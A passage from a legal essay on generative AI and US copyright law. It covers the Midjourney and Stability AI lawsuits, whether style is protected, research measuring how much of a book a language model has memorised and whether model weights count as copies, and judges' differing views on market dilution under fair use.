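But lawful parodies do not excuse the pictures in the complaint. A picture of Yoda with a lightsaber, made to look like a film frame, makes no evident comment on Yoda. Fan art is not automatically fair use either, since much of it gives fans another picture of a character they like. Midjourney also sells the service that makes the pictures, whatever its customers do with them. The later section on liability discusses whether Midjourney or the customer makes the copy.

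#### The studios' own use of AI

Midjourney has tried to use the studios' conduct against them. It said in its answer that dozens of its subscribers had signed up with the studios' corporate email addresses. It then asked for documents about the studios' work with generative AI, and for every prompt the studios had tried on Midjourney while preparing the case.

On 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge granted part of the first request and refused the second (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Midjourney argued that if the studios were building the same kind of model, they were conceding that the technology was transformative. The judge disagreed because the first factor concerns the defendant's use of the works, not what the owner does in its own business. He did order the studios to produce documents on AI tools meant to generate pictures or videos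 of their characters for consumers, but not on purely internal tools. The consumer products show what market the studios might lose, which bears on the fourth factor.

Midjourney asked for a review of the order two weeks later. According to Grant, it argued that studios' training on other people's works is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair. Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Midjourney gave internal storyboarding as an example. The argument has some value as evidence of industry custom, but it cannot decide the case, because a studio that copies without permission may infringe someone else's copyright without giving Midjourney a right to copy Bart Simpson.

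The ruling on prompts may matter more. The judge held that prompts the studios tried but left out of the complaint would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it took to get an infringing picture. A picture that infringes on the first attempt is quite different evidence from one that took five hundred attempts. But the case also involves tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works, and the two sides were finalising a method for sampling them. A fair sample would show what ordinary customers asked for and received.

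By the end of September 2026, no judge had decided whether Midjourney's training or outputs were fair use. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September the court approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the image and video data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Midjourney's motion against the contributory infringement claim was still pending.

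The studios have brought a similar case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their claims that MiniMax produced near-perfect likenesses of their characters, according to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The judge found the claims plausible but did not decide whether any video infringed.

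### Artists and their styles

Studios can base an infringement claim on a character, but many illustrators and painters mainly want to stop people from generating pictures that look like theirs. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that users of the image model Stable Diffusion had included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, in about 93,000 prompts.

Rutkowski later joined *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists filed it in January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, their claims included infringement through works generated "in the style" of the artists.

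On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let the artists amend their claims. He allowed Andersen to proceed with her claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training. He doubted that a derivative-work claim could succeed without substantial similarity, and the artists had acknowledged that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. Ball, Lalla and colleagues note in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* that he was the first federal judge to rule on such claims at this stage.

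The artists amended their complaint, adding plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, the developer Runway. Manatt's *Artists’ Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Orrick allowed claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement and some trademark claims to proceed. He did not hold that copyright protects style. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, reports that he found it plausible that the models themselves were infringing copies, but said that this depended on whether the artists' works were inside the systems in some form.

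The artists' trademark claims also concern style. Trade dress is the look by which buyers recognise who made a product. In their part of the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists ask whether Midjourney misappropriated their trade dress by imitating their "distinctive artistic styles", and whether it led people to think that they had endorsed the service. They had alleged that Midjourney's chief executive published a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles it could imitate. Such claims require proof that buyers associate a look with one artist and are likely to be confused, so they would not help an artist whose imitators make clear that she was not involved in their pictures.

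In January 2026 the artists asked to amend their complaint again, citing evidence of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. They say the class may include millions of people. The companies reply that individual questions will outweigh the common ones. This is a strong objection to any class claim over outputs, since each artist would have to match particular outputs to her own pictures. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported in February that Orrick had moved the summary judgment hearing to February 2027. He has since postponed it to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), so this case may be one of the last of these lawsuits to get a ruling on fair use, although it was the first filed.

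### Does copyright really leave style free?

*Elements of Style* (2024), by the copyright scholar Benjamin Sobel, argues that when courts compare works, they protect some of what people ordinarily call style, even though lawyers often say that copyright does not protect style.

*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) shows that a similar style can add to other similarities in an infringement claim. Saul Steinberg had drawn a cover for *The New Yorker* in which a few Manhattan blocks are larger than the rest of the world. Columbia's poster for *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same sketchy manner and a similar bird's-eye view. The judge ruled for Steinberg and wrote that style is "one ingredient of 'expression'". But the poster also copied details of individual buildings, so the case does not show that a similar style alone is enough to infringe.

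The main objection to a right over style is that it would give artists control of ideas. Section 102(b) excludes methods and concepts from copyright, and a style is largely a set of methods, such as flat colour, heavy outlines or a low horizon. If Picasso and Braque had owned Cubism, later painters would have needed their permission to break a face into planes. Such a right would also help large companies at least as much as individual artists. Disney and Universal say that the Simpsons characters are visually distinct partly because of the show's animation style. That description is fair, but a right over the style itself would let Disney object to any cartoon family with yellow skin and round, bulging eyes. The U.S. Copyright Office considered protection for artistic style in its 2024 report on digital replicas and did not recommend it.

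A narrower version of Sobel's point still holds despite this reply. Calling something a style does not settle whether it is free to use, because the word covers both general methods and particular choices. Suppose an illustrator paints foxes in thick ink under orange skies. Anyone may use thick ink, orange skies and foxes, even all together. But if a generated picture also shows her fox curled around a lighthouse, with its tail forming the path to the door, it copies a specific composition, and the user's request for "her style" does not excuse the copying.

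The same dispute has reached photography. EVOX Productions has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. The companies argue that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If the outputs share only even lighting and a plain background with EVOX's pictures, the argument should succeed. It does not apply to the copying of the photographs for training, which the companies claim is fair use.

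Some developers restrict more than copyright requires. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users had it redraw family photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said it would refuse requests for the style of an individual living artist but would allow broader studio styles. A family portrait with soft colours and large eyes probably takes no protected expression from a Ghibli film. If the model adds the Ghibli character Totoro, the picture may infringe even though the user asked only for a style. The "Pixar" prompt in the studios' complaint had the same result.

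### One character, three uses

Pilchard is a hypothetical cartoon character, a blue heron who wears a dented brass diving helmet and delivers letters that he carries in a teapot. He has looked and behaved the same in four films, so he should pass the *Towle* test. The studio that owns him sells posters, toys and picture books. Three people ask an image model for Pilchard, and each gets a clear likeness in a new pose. All three pictures are substantially similar to the character, so the remaining question is whether each is fair use. After *Warhol*, that depends on what each person does with the picture.

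**A parody.** The films present Pilchard as cheerful because he never takes a day off. A cartoonist publishes a strip in which Pilchard collapses on his round, and the post office gives his helmet and teapot to another heron before he reaches hospital. She needs to use Pilchard because the strip mocks the films' view of work. The first factor therefore favours her, even if she sells the strip. She has used his appearance but no scenes from the films, and few parents would buy the strip instead of a picture book. If the strip makes some of them like the films less, that loss does not count under the fourth factor because it results from criticism. Her use is probably fair, but it would be harder to defend if the strip satirised something else.

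A seller prints a poster of the studio's character Pilchard watching a sunset and charges $20. The poster serves the same purpose as the studio's own posters, decorating a child's bedroom, and the seller has no reason to choose Pilchard except that people like him. The studio has never published such a scene, but adding one, however beautiful, makes the poster a derivative work rather than a transformative use. The fourth factor also weighs against the seller, since someone who buys this poster has less need for an official one.

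**A private storyboard.** A director is planning an advertisement with a new bird character that her designer has not yet drawn. She uses Pilchard as a stand-in in twelve rough frames to work out the camera movements, shows them to two colleagues and deletes them once the new bird is ready. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg, said that it has "never been the law" that someone infringes before finishing a painting. This goes too far, because the reproduction right also covers private, unfinished copies.

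The director has a better argument under fair use. Her frames help her plan a different work, nobody watches them for entertainment, and the finished advertisement contains nothing of Pilchard. Her case is weaker because she chose him for convenience. As the facts of *Warhol* showed, owners sometimes license pictures as artists' references, so there can be a market for private working copies. If the studio does not sell such licences, it suffers almost no harm and she probably wins. If the frames were instead plans for an unlicensed Pilchard film, they would serve the purpose of an adaptation, and keeping them private would help her much less.

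She should also check Midjourney's settings. Its terms make prompts and outputs public by default, as Tushnet notes, so strangers may be able to see a storyboard that the director thinks is private.

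## How often do models reproduce protected works, and does the model itself hold copies?

The outputs in the lawsuits prove that models can reproduce lyrics, plots and cartoon characters, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because lawyers picked them. Researchers have instead taken known works and measured how much of each one a model has memorised. Their results also bear on whether a company that keeps or distributes a model's weights is keeping or distributing copies of those works, even if nobody ever prompts the model to output them.

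### Measuring memorisation

Researchers can't read a novel directly from a model's weights, so they rely on extraction. For example, a researcher might choose a passage of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, from the lighthouse novel, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. In the older form of this test, the software always takes the most probable token, so each passage either passes or fails. This misses passages that the model would reproduce on some runs when the software picks tokens partly by chance.

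Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage word for word. They ran the true passage through the model once and multiplied the probabilities it gave to each of the 50 correct tokens. A result of 50 per cent means that the same prompt would produce the exact continuation about half the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1 per cent, or once in a thousand attempts.

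That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a passage reaches it only if the model gives fifty consecutive correct tokens an average probability of about 87 per cent. To check that lucky guesses could not pass, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models in the study. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. Among about 62,000 test passages from one novel, the most likely continuation had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion.

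For each book, the researchers tested a passage starting at every tenth character, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. This let them calculate the share of the book's text that lay inside at least one extracted passage.

### Large differences between books

The study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew half of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

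Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the most memorised text, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages from Books3 on average. But it had memorised a few books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares the *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. It gives the share of each book that a model would reproduce, passage by passage, with at least the stated probability.

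| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

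All three models had trained on both books, so inclusion in the training data does not explain the gap. Passages from popular books tend to be repeated across the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Memorisation also depends on the developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for similarly sized models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, though nobody outside those two companies knows whether they trained on the whole book.

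Extracting a book in short pieces requires already having much of its text, so the researchers tried a method closer to what a pirate would want. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, then repeatedly prompted it with its own output. Their program supplied the chapter headings but no other help. The model produced a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match in a word-level comparison. The procedure involves no randomness, so it gives the same result each time.

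The same method failed on *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper report that the model wrote new prose but named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. It had evidently learned something about the novel without memorising its text.

A low score can understate how much of a book a model can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The figures for other books barely changed with longer prompts. The scores are therefore minimums. The models are also no longer new, as the latest of the 14 dates from the end of 2024.

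These results create problems for both sides in court. Developers have cited low average rates to argue that memorisation is a rare bug, but a low average doesn't rebut a claim by the owner of a book that the model can reproduce. Authors who bring class actions have to show that their claims raise common questions, which is harder because memorisation varies even between books by the same author. A judge might have to order a separate test for every book in the class.

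Commercial systems are harder to study because outsiders cannot see the weights and the companies add filters. Lemley and Cooper describe a January 2026 study that still extracted long, near-verbatim passages of books from four companies' products, though the effort required varied considerably by product.

### Near-copies and pictures without a source

An exact-match test misses a copied passage if the model replaces one comma with a semicolon, although no court would excuse the copying for that reason. Counting near-copies is difficult because allowing just two wrong tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion possible variants.

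Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate the probability of near-verbatim copying with less computation. At each step, their program keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that differ from the original by no more than five tokens. The total is a minimum estimate, since the program may have discarded some near-copies.

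For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72 per cent chance of producing a near-copy. The largest Llama 2 model could produce near-copies of 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that the exact test had missed. The differences were often as small as a space beside a dash. *Gatsby* is out of copyright in the United States and circulates in many editions, so these results probably overstate how much a model would reproduce of an ordinary recent novel. In a sample of Wikipedia text used to train OLMo 2 32B, 0.61 per cent of passages counted as reproducible under the oldest test and 2.57 per cent, about four times as many, under the new test that includes near-copies.

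A generated picture may have no identifiable source. Sag cites a paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Diffusion models are image models that work by removing noise. A simple way to think about attribution is to ask whether the output would change if the developer had left one picture out of the training data. If the model learned lighthouses from fifty thousand photographs, leaving out any one of them would probably not change the lighthouse it draws, so no single photographer can say that the output came from her work.

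This is evidence against the theory that every output copies every training image. An output can still infringe, however, since a generated picture of Snoopy can infringe copyright no matter which pictures the model learned the character from.

### Is memorisation the same as copying?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, by Adi Haviv and four other scholars of law and computer science, warns against treating extraction results as proof of infringement, partly because of what the tests measure. A memorisation test would count memorised phone numbers, stock phrases and watermarks, which copyright protects weakly or not at all. It would miss a novel's plot retold in new words or Mario drawn in a new pose, because a model can produce these without repeating any training item.

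Haviv and colleagues also object that extraction does not show that the model contains a copy. Software can open a PDF without knowing what the document says, but researchers extracted *Gatsby* by typing in parts of the book. They compare this to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains information about what the person saw, but a separate program that has learned from other images fills in the gaps, and nobody would say that the brain holds a copy of the picture. They add that an encrypted file is arguably not a copy if no one has the key, even though the file contains all the information.

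Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt determines whether memorised text appears but does not supply the text. If it did, the same prompts would also have worked on books the models had never trained on, and they did not work in the tests on 2025 books. The brain-scan comparison fails for a similar reason, because in extraction the model itself generates the passage and no second system fills in the gaps.

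The reply is scientifically convincing, at least for strongly memorised books. A prompt of a few words produced 304 pages, so the rest of the text cannot have come from the prompt. The encryption example also does little to support the other side here, because the "key" to *Harry Potter* is its opening line, which anyone can easily find.

Haviv and colleagues are more convincing about outputs. They want researchers to ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity persists across prompts, and whether a similar text could have arisen without access to the original. Courts would want to know the same things. Lemley and Cooper would also prefer that infringement depend only on outputs, but they doubt that this is the law now. Courts have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone, and the Copyright Act covers a copy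 that someone could reproduce, even if nobody perceives it.

### When are the weights a copy?

The Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", meaning that the object holds it stably enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, with a machine if necessary. A disk full of weights is a material object, and the weights stay the same from one use to the next. It is harder to say whether the *work* is fixed there when the same prompt only sometimes produces it. US courts have not answered this question, and a German and an English court reached opposite results in November 2025.

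Lemley and Cooper compare language models to two older technologies. A compressed music file is a copy of a song, even though it looks nothing like one and may have lost some detail, because playing it produces the song every time. Microsoft Word can produce any novel ever written but contains none of them, since the user would have to type the novel in. Language models fall between the two, and whether a model is closer to the music file or to Word for a particular book depends on how much the user must supply to get the book out.

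This leads to what they call a functional answer. A model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B would therefore contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not, as far as present methods can detect, of *Sandman Slim*.

Some works fall between these cases, appearing only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the model probably doesn't hold copies of them. If a prompt produces 999 unrelated texts and one infringing one, nobody would say that the model already held the 999 as finished texts, so it seems odd to say that it held the infringing one. On this view, the model holds ingredients, and the software creates the copy when it combines them.

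Counting attempts is a weak test because the count depends on the extraction method. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be far more probable than any alternative, and software that searches for the most probable text would then find it on the first try. Whether the same weights contain a copy would depend on the program used to read them, and researchers could turn a lawful model into an infringing one by publishing a better method. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change with the state of extraction research, and they call their own result unsatisfying as policy.

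The Copyright Office takes a simpler approach. As Lemley and Cooper describe it, the Office reasons that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is also fixed. This reasoning does not depend on the latest technique, but it leaves open what "contained" means for a work that appears once in a thousand runs. If any trace were enough, a developer could infringe through text that no one will ever see. The functional test is less stable but easier to defend, because it depends on what a person can get from the file.

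Judges have rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Cooper and colleagues suggest more narrowly that a particular model may be a derivative work of a particular book because it contains a large amount of that book's protected expression. To support this claim, the book's copyright owner would need test results for that model and that book.

### Consequences for open-weight models

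If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, or of more than a trivial part of it, so does every duplicate of the weights. A company that releases its weights would therefore give a copy of that material to everyone who downloads them, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers makes a limited number of duplicates and keeps them to itself.

Cooper and colleagues report that users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B 105,029 times from one popular site in May 2025. If it has been downloaded a million times since its release, which they consider a conservative guess, Meta may have been responsible for a million infringing distributions of *Harry Potter*. Damages would not automatically rise in the same proportion, because statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss, are capped at $150,000 for each work infringed, however many people download it. The number of memorised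 books matters more. If the model had, hypothetically, memorised a thousand, the maximum would be $150 million.

Courts may also order infringing copies to be destroyed. A milder remedy would be to remove the book from the model and keep the model, but Lemley and Cooper say that removing information completely from trained weights is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

A developer would have two main defences. One is that the copying is trivial. Courts have excused films in which a protected picture appears so briefly in the background that viewers would not notice it, and a developer could argue that copying is just as trivial when hardly anyone can extract the text from the model. No court has yet extended the rule to such text.

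The other defence is fair use, which succeeded for the training in *Bartz* because none of the authors' text reached the public. That argument is weaker for a company that has published its model's weights, since the public then has the copy in the model.

Copyright may therefore burden open developers more than closed ones for the same memorised text. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for this difference, but they do not favour a blanket exemption either. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, and lawmakers might be less willing to protect a developer who deliberately trained on the same books repeatedly.

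### From laboratory rates to daily volume

Even a small percentage of infringing outputs matters when a service generates many outputs. Suppose a service generates 10 million a day. If 0.01 per cent of them infringe, there are 1,000 infringements a day, rising to 100,000 if 1 per cent do.

It is tempting to take the percentage from an extraction study, but the studies measure something else. When Llama 3.1 70B reproduces 43 per cent of *Harry Potter* at even odds or better, that is a share of one book's text, and it assumes that somebody types the words that come just before each passage. The daily figure is a share of all requests, most of which have nothing to do with any novel. A rough formula separates the parts:

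infringing outputs = all outputs × share of requests that invite a protected work × chance that the answer infringes

An extraction study helps estimate only the last term. If one request in 10,000 invited a protected work and one in ten answers to those requests infringed, the service would produce 100 infringing outputs a day, but both rates are guesses. Cooper and colleagues make a similar calculation for a passage that the model has a 0.1 per cent probability of reproducing when given the words that precede it. If a million users entered those words, about 1,000 would receive the memorised text. The arithmetic is right, but it does not estimate how many people would enter those words.

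Even the last term is approximate, because fifty matching tokens are about 37 words, which may be too little to infringe, and the measure misses a paraphrased plot, which could infringe. The main tests also used models that continue a text, without the chatbot training and filters of a commercial product.

### Evidence from ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots of that year everyday tasks, such as writing a travel blog, a film review or a tutorial. They searched ten terabytes of web text for strings that matched the chatbots' output. On average, 7 to 15 per cent of a model's writing consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. People doing comparable tasks mostly had less overlap, apart from a few film reviewers who had plagiarised.

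Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. At those rates, the imaginary service would produce 250,000 and 1,000 such outputs a day. These matches are not necessarily infringements. A hundred characters is one ordinary sentence, and the longest match in the study came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server, where much of the wording is functional. Factual and explanatory writing, which copyright usually protects less, produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

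In the New York litigation, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million real ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) gives the rate as 0.00012 per cent and notes that it is disputed. At that rate, the imaginary service would produce 12 such outputs a day if each conversation is treated as one output.

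Microsoft's figure looks very different. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. That is about 0.7 per cent, or some 73,000 a day at the imaginary service. The two products may differ, and a 16-word match is also a very loose test. It would catch a quotation from a politician's speech that appeared in a hundred newspapers, and could catch an article the assistant had just looked up, which involves no memorisation.

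Both counts come from defendants, and they depend as much on which conversations were chosen as on which test was used. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business customers and developers who reach the model through their own software. *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) puts the sample at less than 0.05 per cent of the conversations OpenAI had stored. If the rest were similar, 24 verbatim outputs in the sample would mean at least 48,000 across all stored conversations.

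They may not be similar. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million outputs, all from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and news articles. A higher rate of reproduction in those outputs would suggest that the filter worked, and that the model could reproduce more than its filtered outputs showed. The publishers have since asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content.

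Even with better records, a search for matching words would miss copying that doesn't reproduce the original's wording. It would hardly detect the summary of *A Game of Thrones* that Judge Stein thought a jury could find infringing, or a picture of Mario.

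## Can the sheer volume of outputs count against fair use?

Most of what generative models produce infringes no copyright. A generated romance novel with its own characters, scenes and sentences takes no protected expression from the romances in the training data. But if people use a model to publish a hundred thousand such novels, human romance writers may sell fewer books. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court disagreed about whether that loss can count against the company that trained the model.

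### Three kinds of market harm

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three harms that an author might claim under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the market for the work (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025).

If a chatbot prints whole chapters of the lighthouse novel or retells its story closely, some people will read that instead of buying the book, which is called market substitution. If the developer trained on the novel without paying, the author can claim that she lost a licence fee. If the chatbot's users publish thousands of new sea stories that copy nothing from the novel, readers may buy those instead or never notice the novel among them, which is called market dilution.

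Chhabria found no substitution, because Llama could reproduce so little of the plaintiffs' books. Google's search tool had let users see as much as 16 per cent of a book in scattered snippets, but the Second Circuit found no significant harm. Chhabria rejected the claim for lost licence fees as circular, since anyone who copies without permission could have paid for a licence. Of the three alleged harms, he thought only dilution could have defeated Meta.

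### Chhabria's theory of dilution

Chhabria's argument starts from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create. Under Supreme Court precedent, the fourth factor covers only harm from substitution. He reasoned that buying a generated romance novel instead of a human author's is a form of substitution even if the generated book copies nothing, and he called this indirect substitution.

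Courts had rarely needed to consider this harm, because fair use cases usually compare an original with one later work, and one similar book can take only so many sales. A language model can generate millions of competing works, each using a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that a human author needs, so the harm may now decide the case. Chhabria therefore expected authors with better evidence to win often, though he thought developers might still win if they trained a model for a non-profit purpose such as medical research, or if the plaintiffs' works faced no serious competition from AI.

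He expected some authors to lose more sales than others. *Master of the Senate*, Robert Caro's book about Lyndon B. Johnson, would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would suffer. Generated mysteries would do little harm to Agatha Christie, but they might keep readers from noticing the next Agatha Christie. He thought news articles, images, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels were especially exposed. Unlike memoirs, which people buy because of who wrote them, gardening guides serve readers who care little about the author.

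This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for infringing outputs. A gardening guide consists largely of facts and methods, so its author would struggle to show that a generated guide infringes. But she might have one of the better dilution claims against the training.

Chhabria would count dilution only to the extent that unlicensed copying caused it. He compared the present market with one in which developers had trained their models without copyrighted books, not with a market without language models. Suppose the lighthouse novel would sell 1,000 copies a year if generative AI did not exist. It now sells 700, and it would sell 750 if developers had trained their models only on out-of-copyright books. The copying therefore caused only 50 of the 300 sales the author lost to AI.

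He expected the copying to make a difference, because evidence in the case showed that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts. Meta's argument that it needed whole books therefore helped it on the third factor but hurt it on the fourth.

### Why Meta still won

The authors hardly argued dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion. When they opposed Meta's motion, they briefly cited an expert report that mentioned articles about generated books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert had examined sales and found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' books, at least in the short period afterwards. Meta had the burden of proof because fair use is a defence, but the authors still needed some evidence to counter that finding. Chhabria said any evidence a jury could rely on would have been enough to avoid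 summary judgment.

He listed four questions that they had left open:

1. Can Llama itself generate such books, or will it soon be able to?
2. Do the generated books compete with these plaintiffs' books, which include a comedian's memoir, a short story collection and a study of domestic violence?
3. How many sales do the plaintiffs lose, and is the loss likely to grow?
4. How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the books?

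The plaintiffs asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about a site that let people download identical copies of books. There, the court only had to infer that people who can get a book free may not pay for it. Chhabria would have had to infer that people would use Llama in particular to write books, that readers would choose those books over the plaintiffs', and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

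Chhabria ruled for Meta, so he did not need his predictions about other cases to reach that result. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) therefore treats his statement that most such training is probably illegal as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts.

### Alsup's schoolchildren and the Copyright Office

Judge Alsup had rejected the idea two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to "an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act is not concerned with that kind of displacement. Chhabria answered that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless books. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*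 called Alsup's comparison "confounding".

Alsup is right that copyright tolerates a great deal of competition from people who learned their craft from earlier books. But his comparison is weak on quantity, because a child needs years to learn to write and then months for each novel. Chhabria's reply is weaker on causation, because if writing has become cheap to produce mainly through computing power and free web text, authors would face much the same volume of competing text even if their books had not been copied. His fourth question is therefore very important, but it is also the hardest to answer.

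The Copyright Office had already supported the dilution theory in its May 2025 report, while admitting that it was entering "uncharted territory". *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes its reasoning at length. The Office thought that thousands of generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written romances in the training data and make them harder to find. It added that outputs in a similar style could also harm the market. It treated the lost sales as an effect of the copying that made the outputs possible, and did not claim that the outputs themselves infringe.

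### Is this ordinary competition?

Judge Stein now has to choose between these views in the OpenAI litigation. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither side. At least 44 discuss dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the dilution theory.

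The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of using the books to train models "to Displace Human Authors". The Association of American Publishers supports them, warning that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of generated books. Kang reports that a group of entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre fiction writers would worry more about losing Amazon sales as the company's models improved.

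Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition". It argues that the fourth factor covers uses that replace an author's protected expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* romances. It says copyright gives her no right to keep competing AI-assisted romances off the market if they infringe nothing.

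That is correct about the new books, but it does not settle whether the developer may copy hers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon illustrate the distinction with Barbara Cartland, another romance novelist. If a thousand people read her and then write romances, they compete with her without infringing. A developer, however, makes copies before its model can write anything, and under section 107, courts consider the effect of that copying. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that promotes competition, adds that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

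Even after this reply, Authors Alliance has a good argument about which effects should count. If a reader wants a story about enemies who fall in love on a ship and buys a generated one, it mostly replaces a premise and a mood, which any author may use. Chhabria pointed out that Accolade's games, which competed lawfully with Sega's, gained nothing from Sega's creative expression, whereas a language model writes better because of the expression in its training books. This shows that the developer benefited from the authors' expression, but not that readers are getting that expression from the new book.

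#### A harm without precedent

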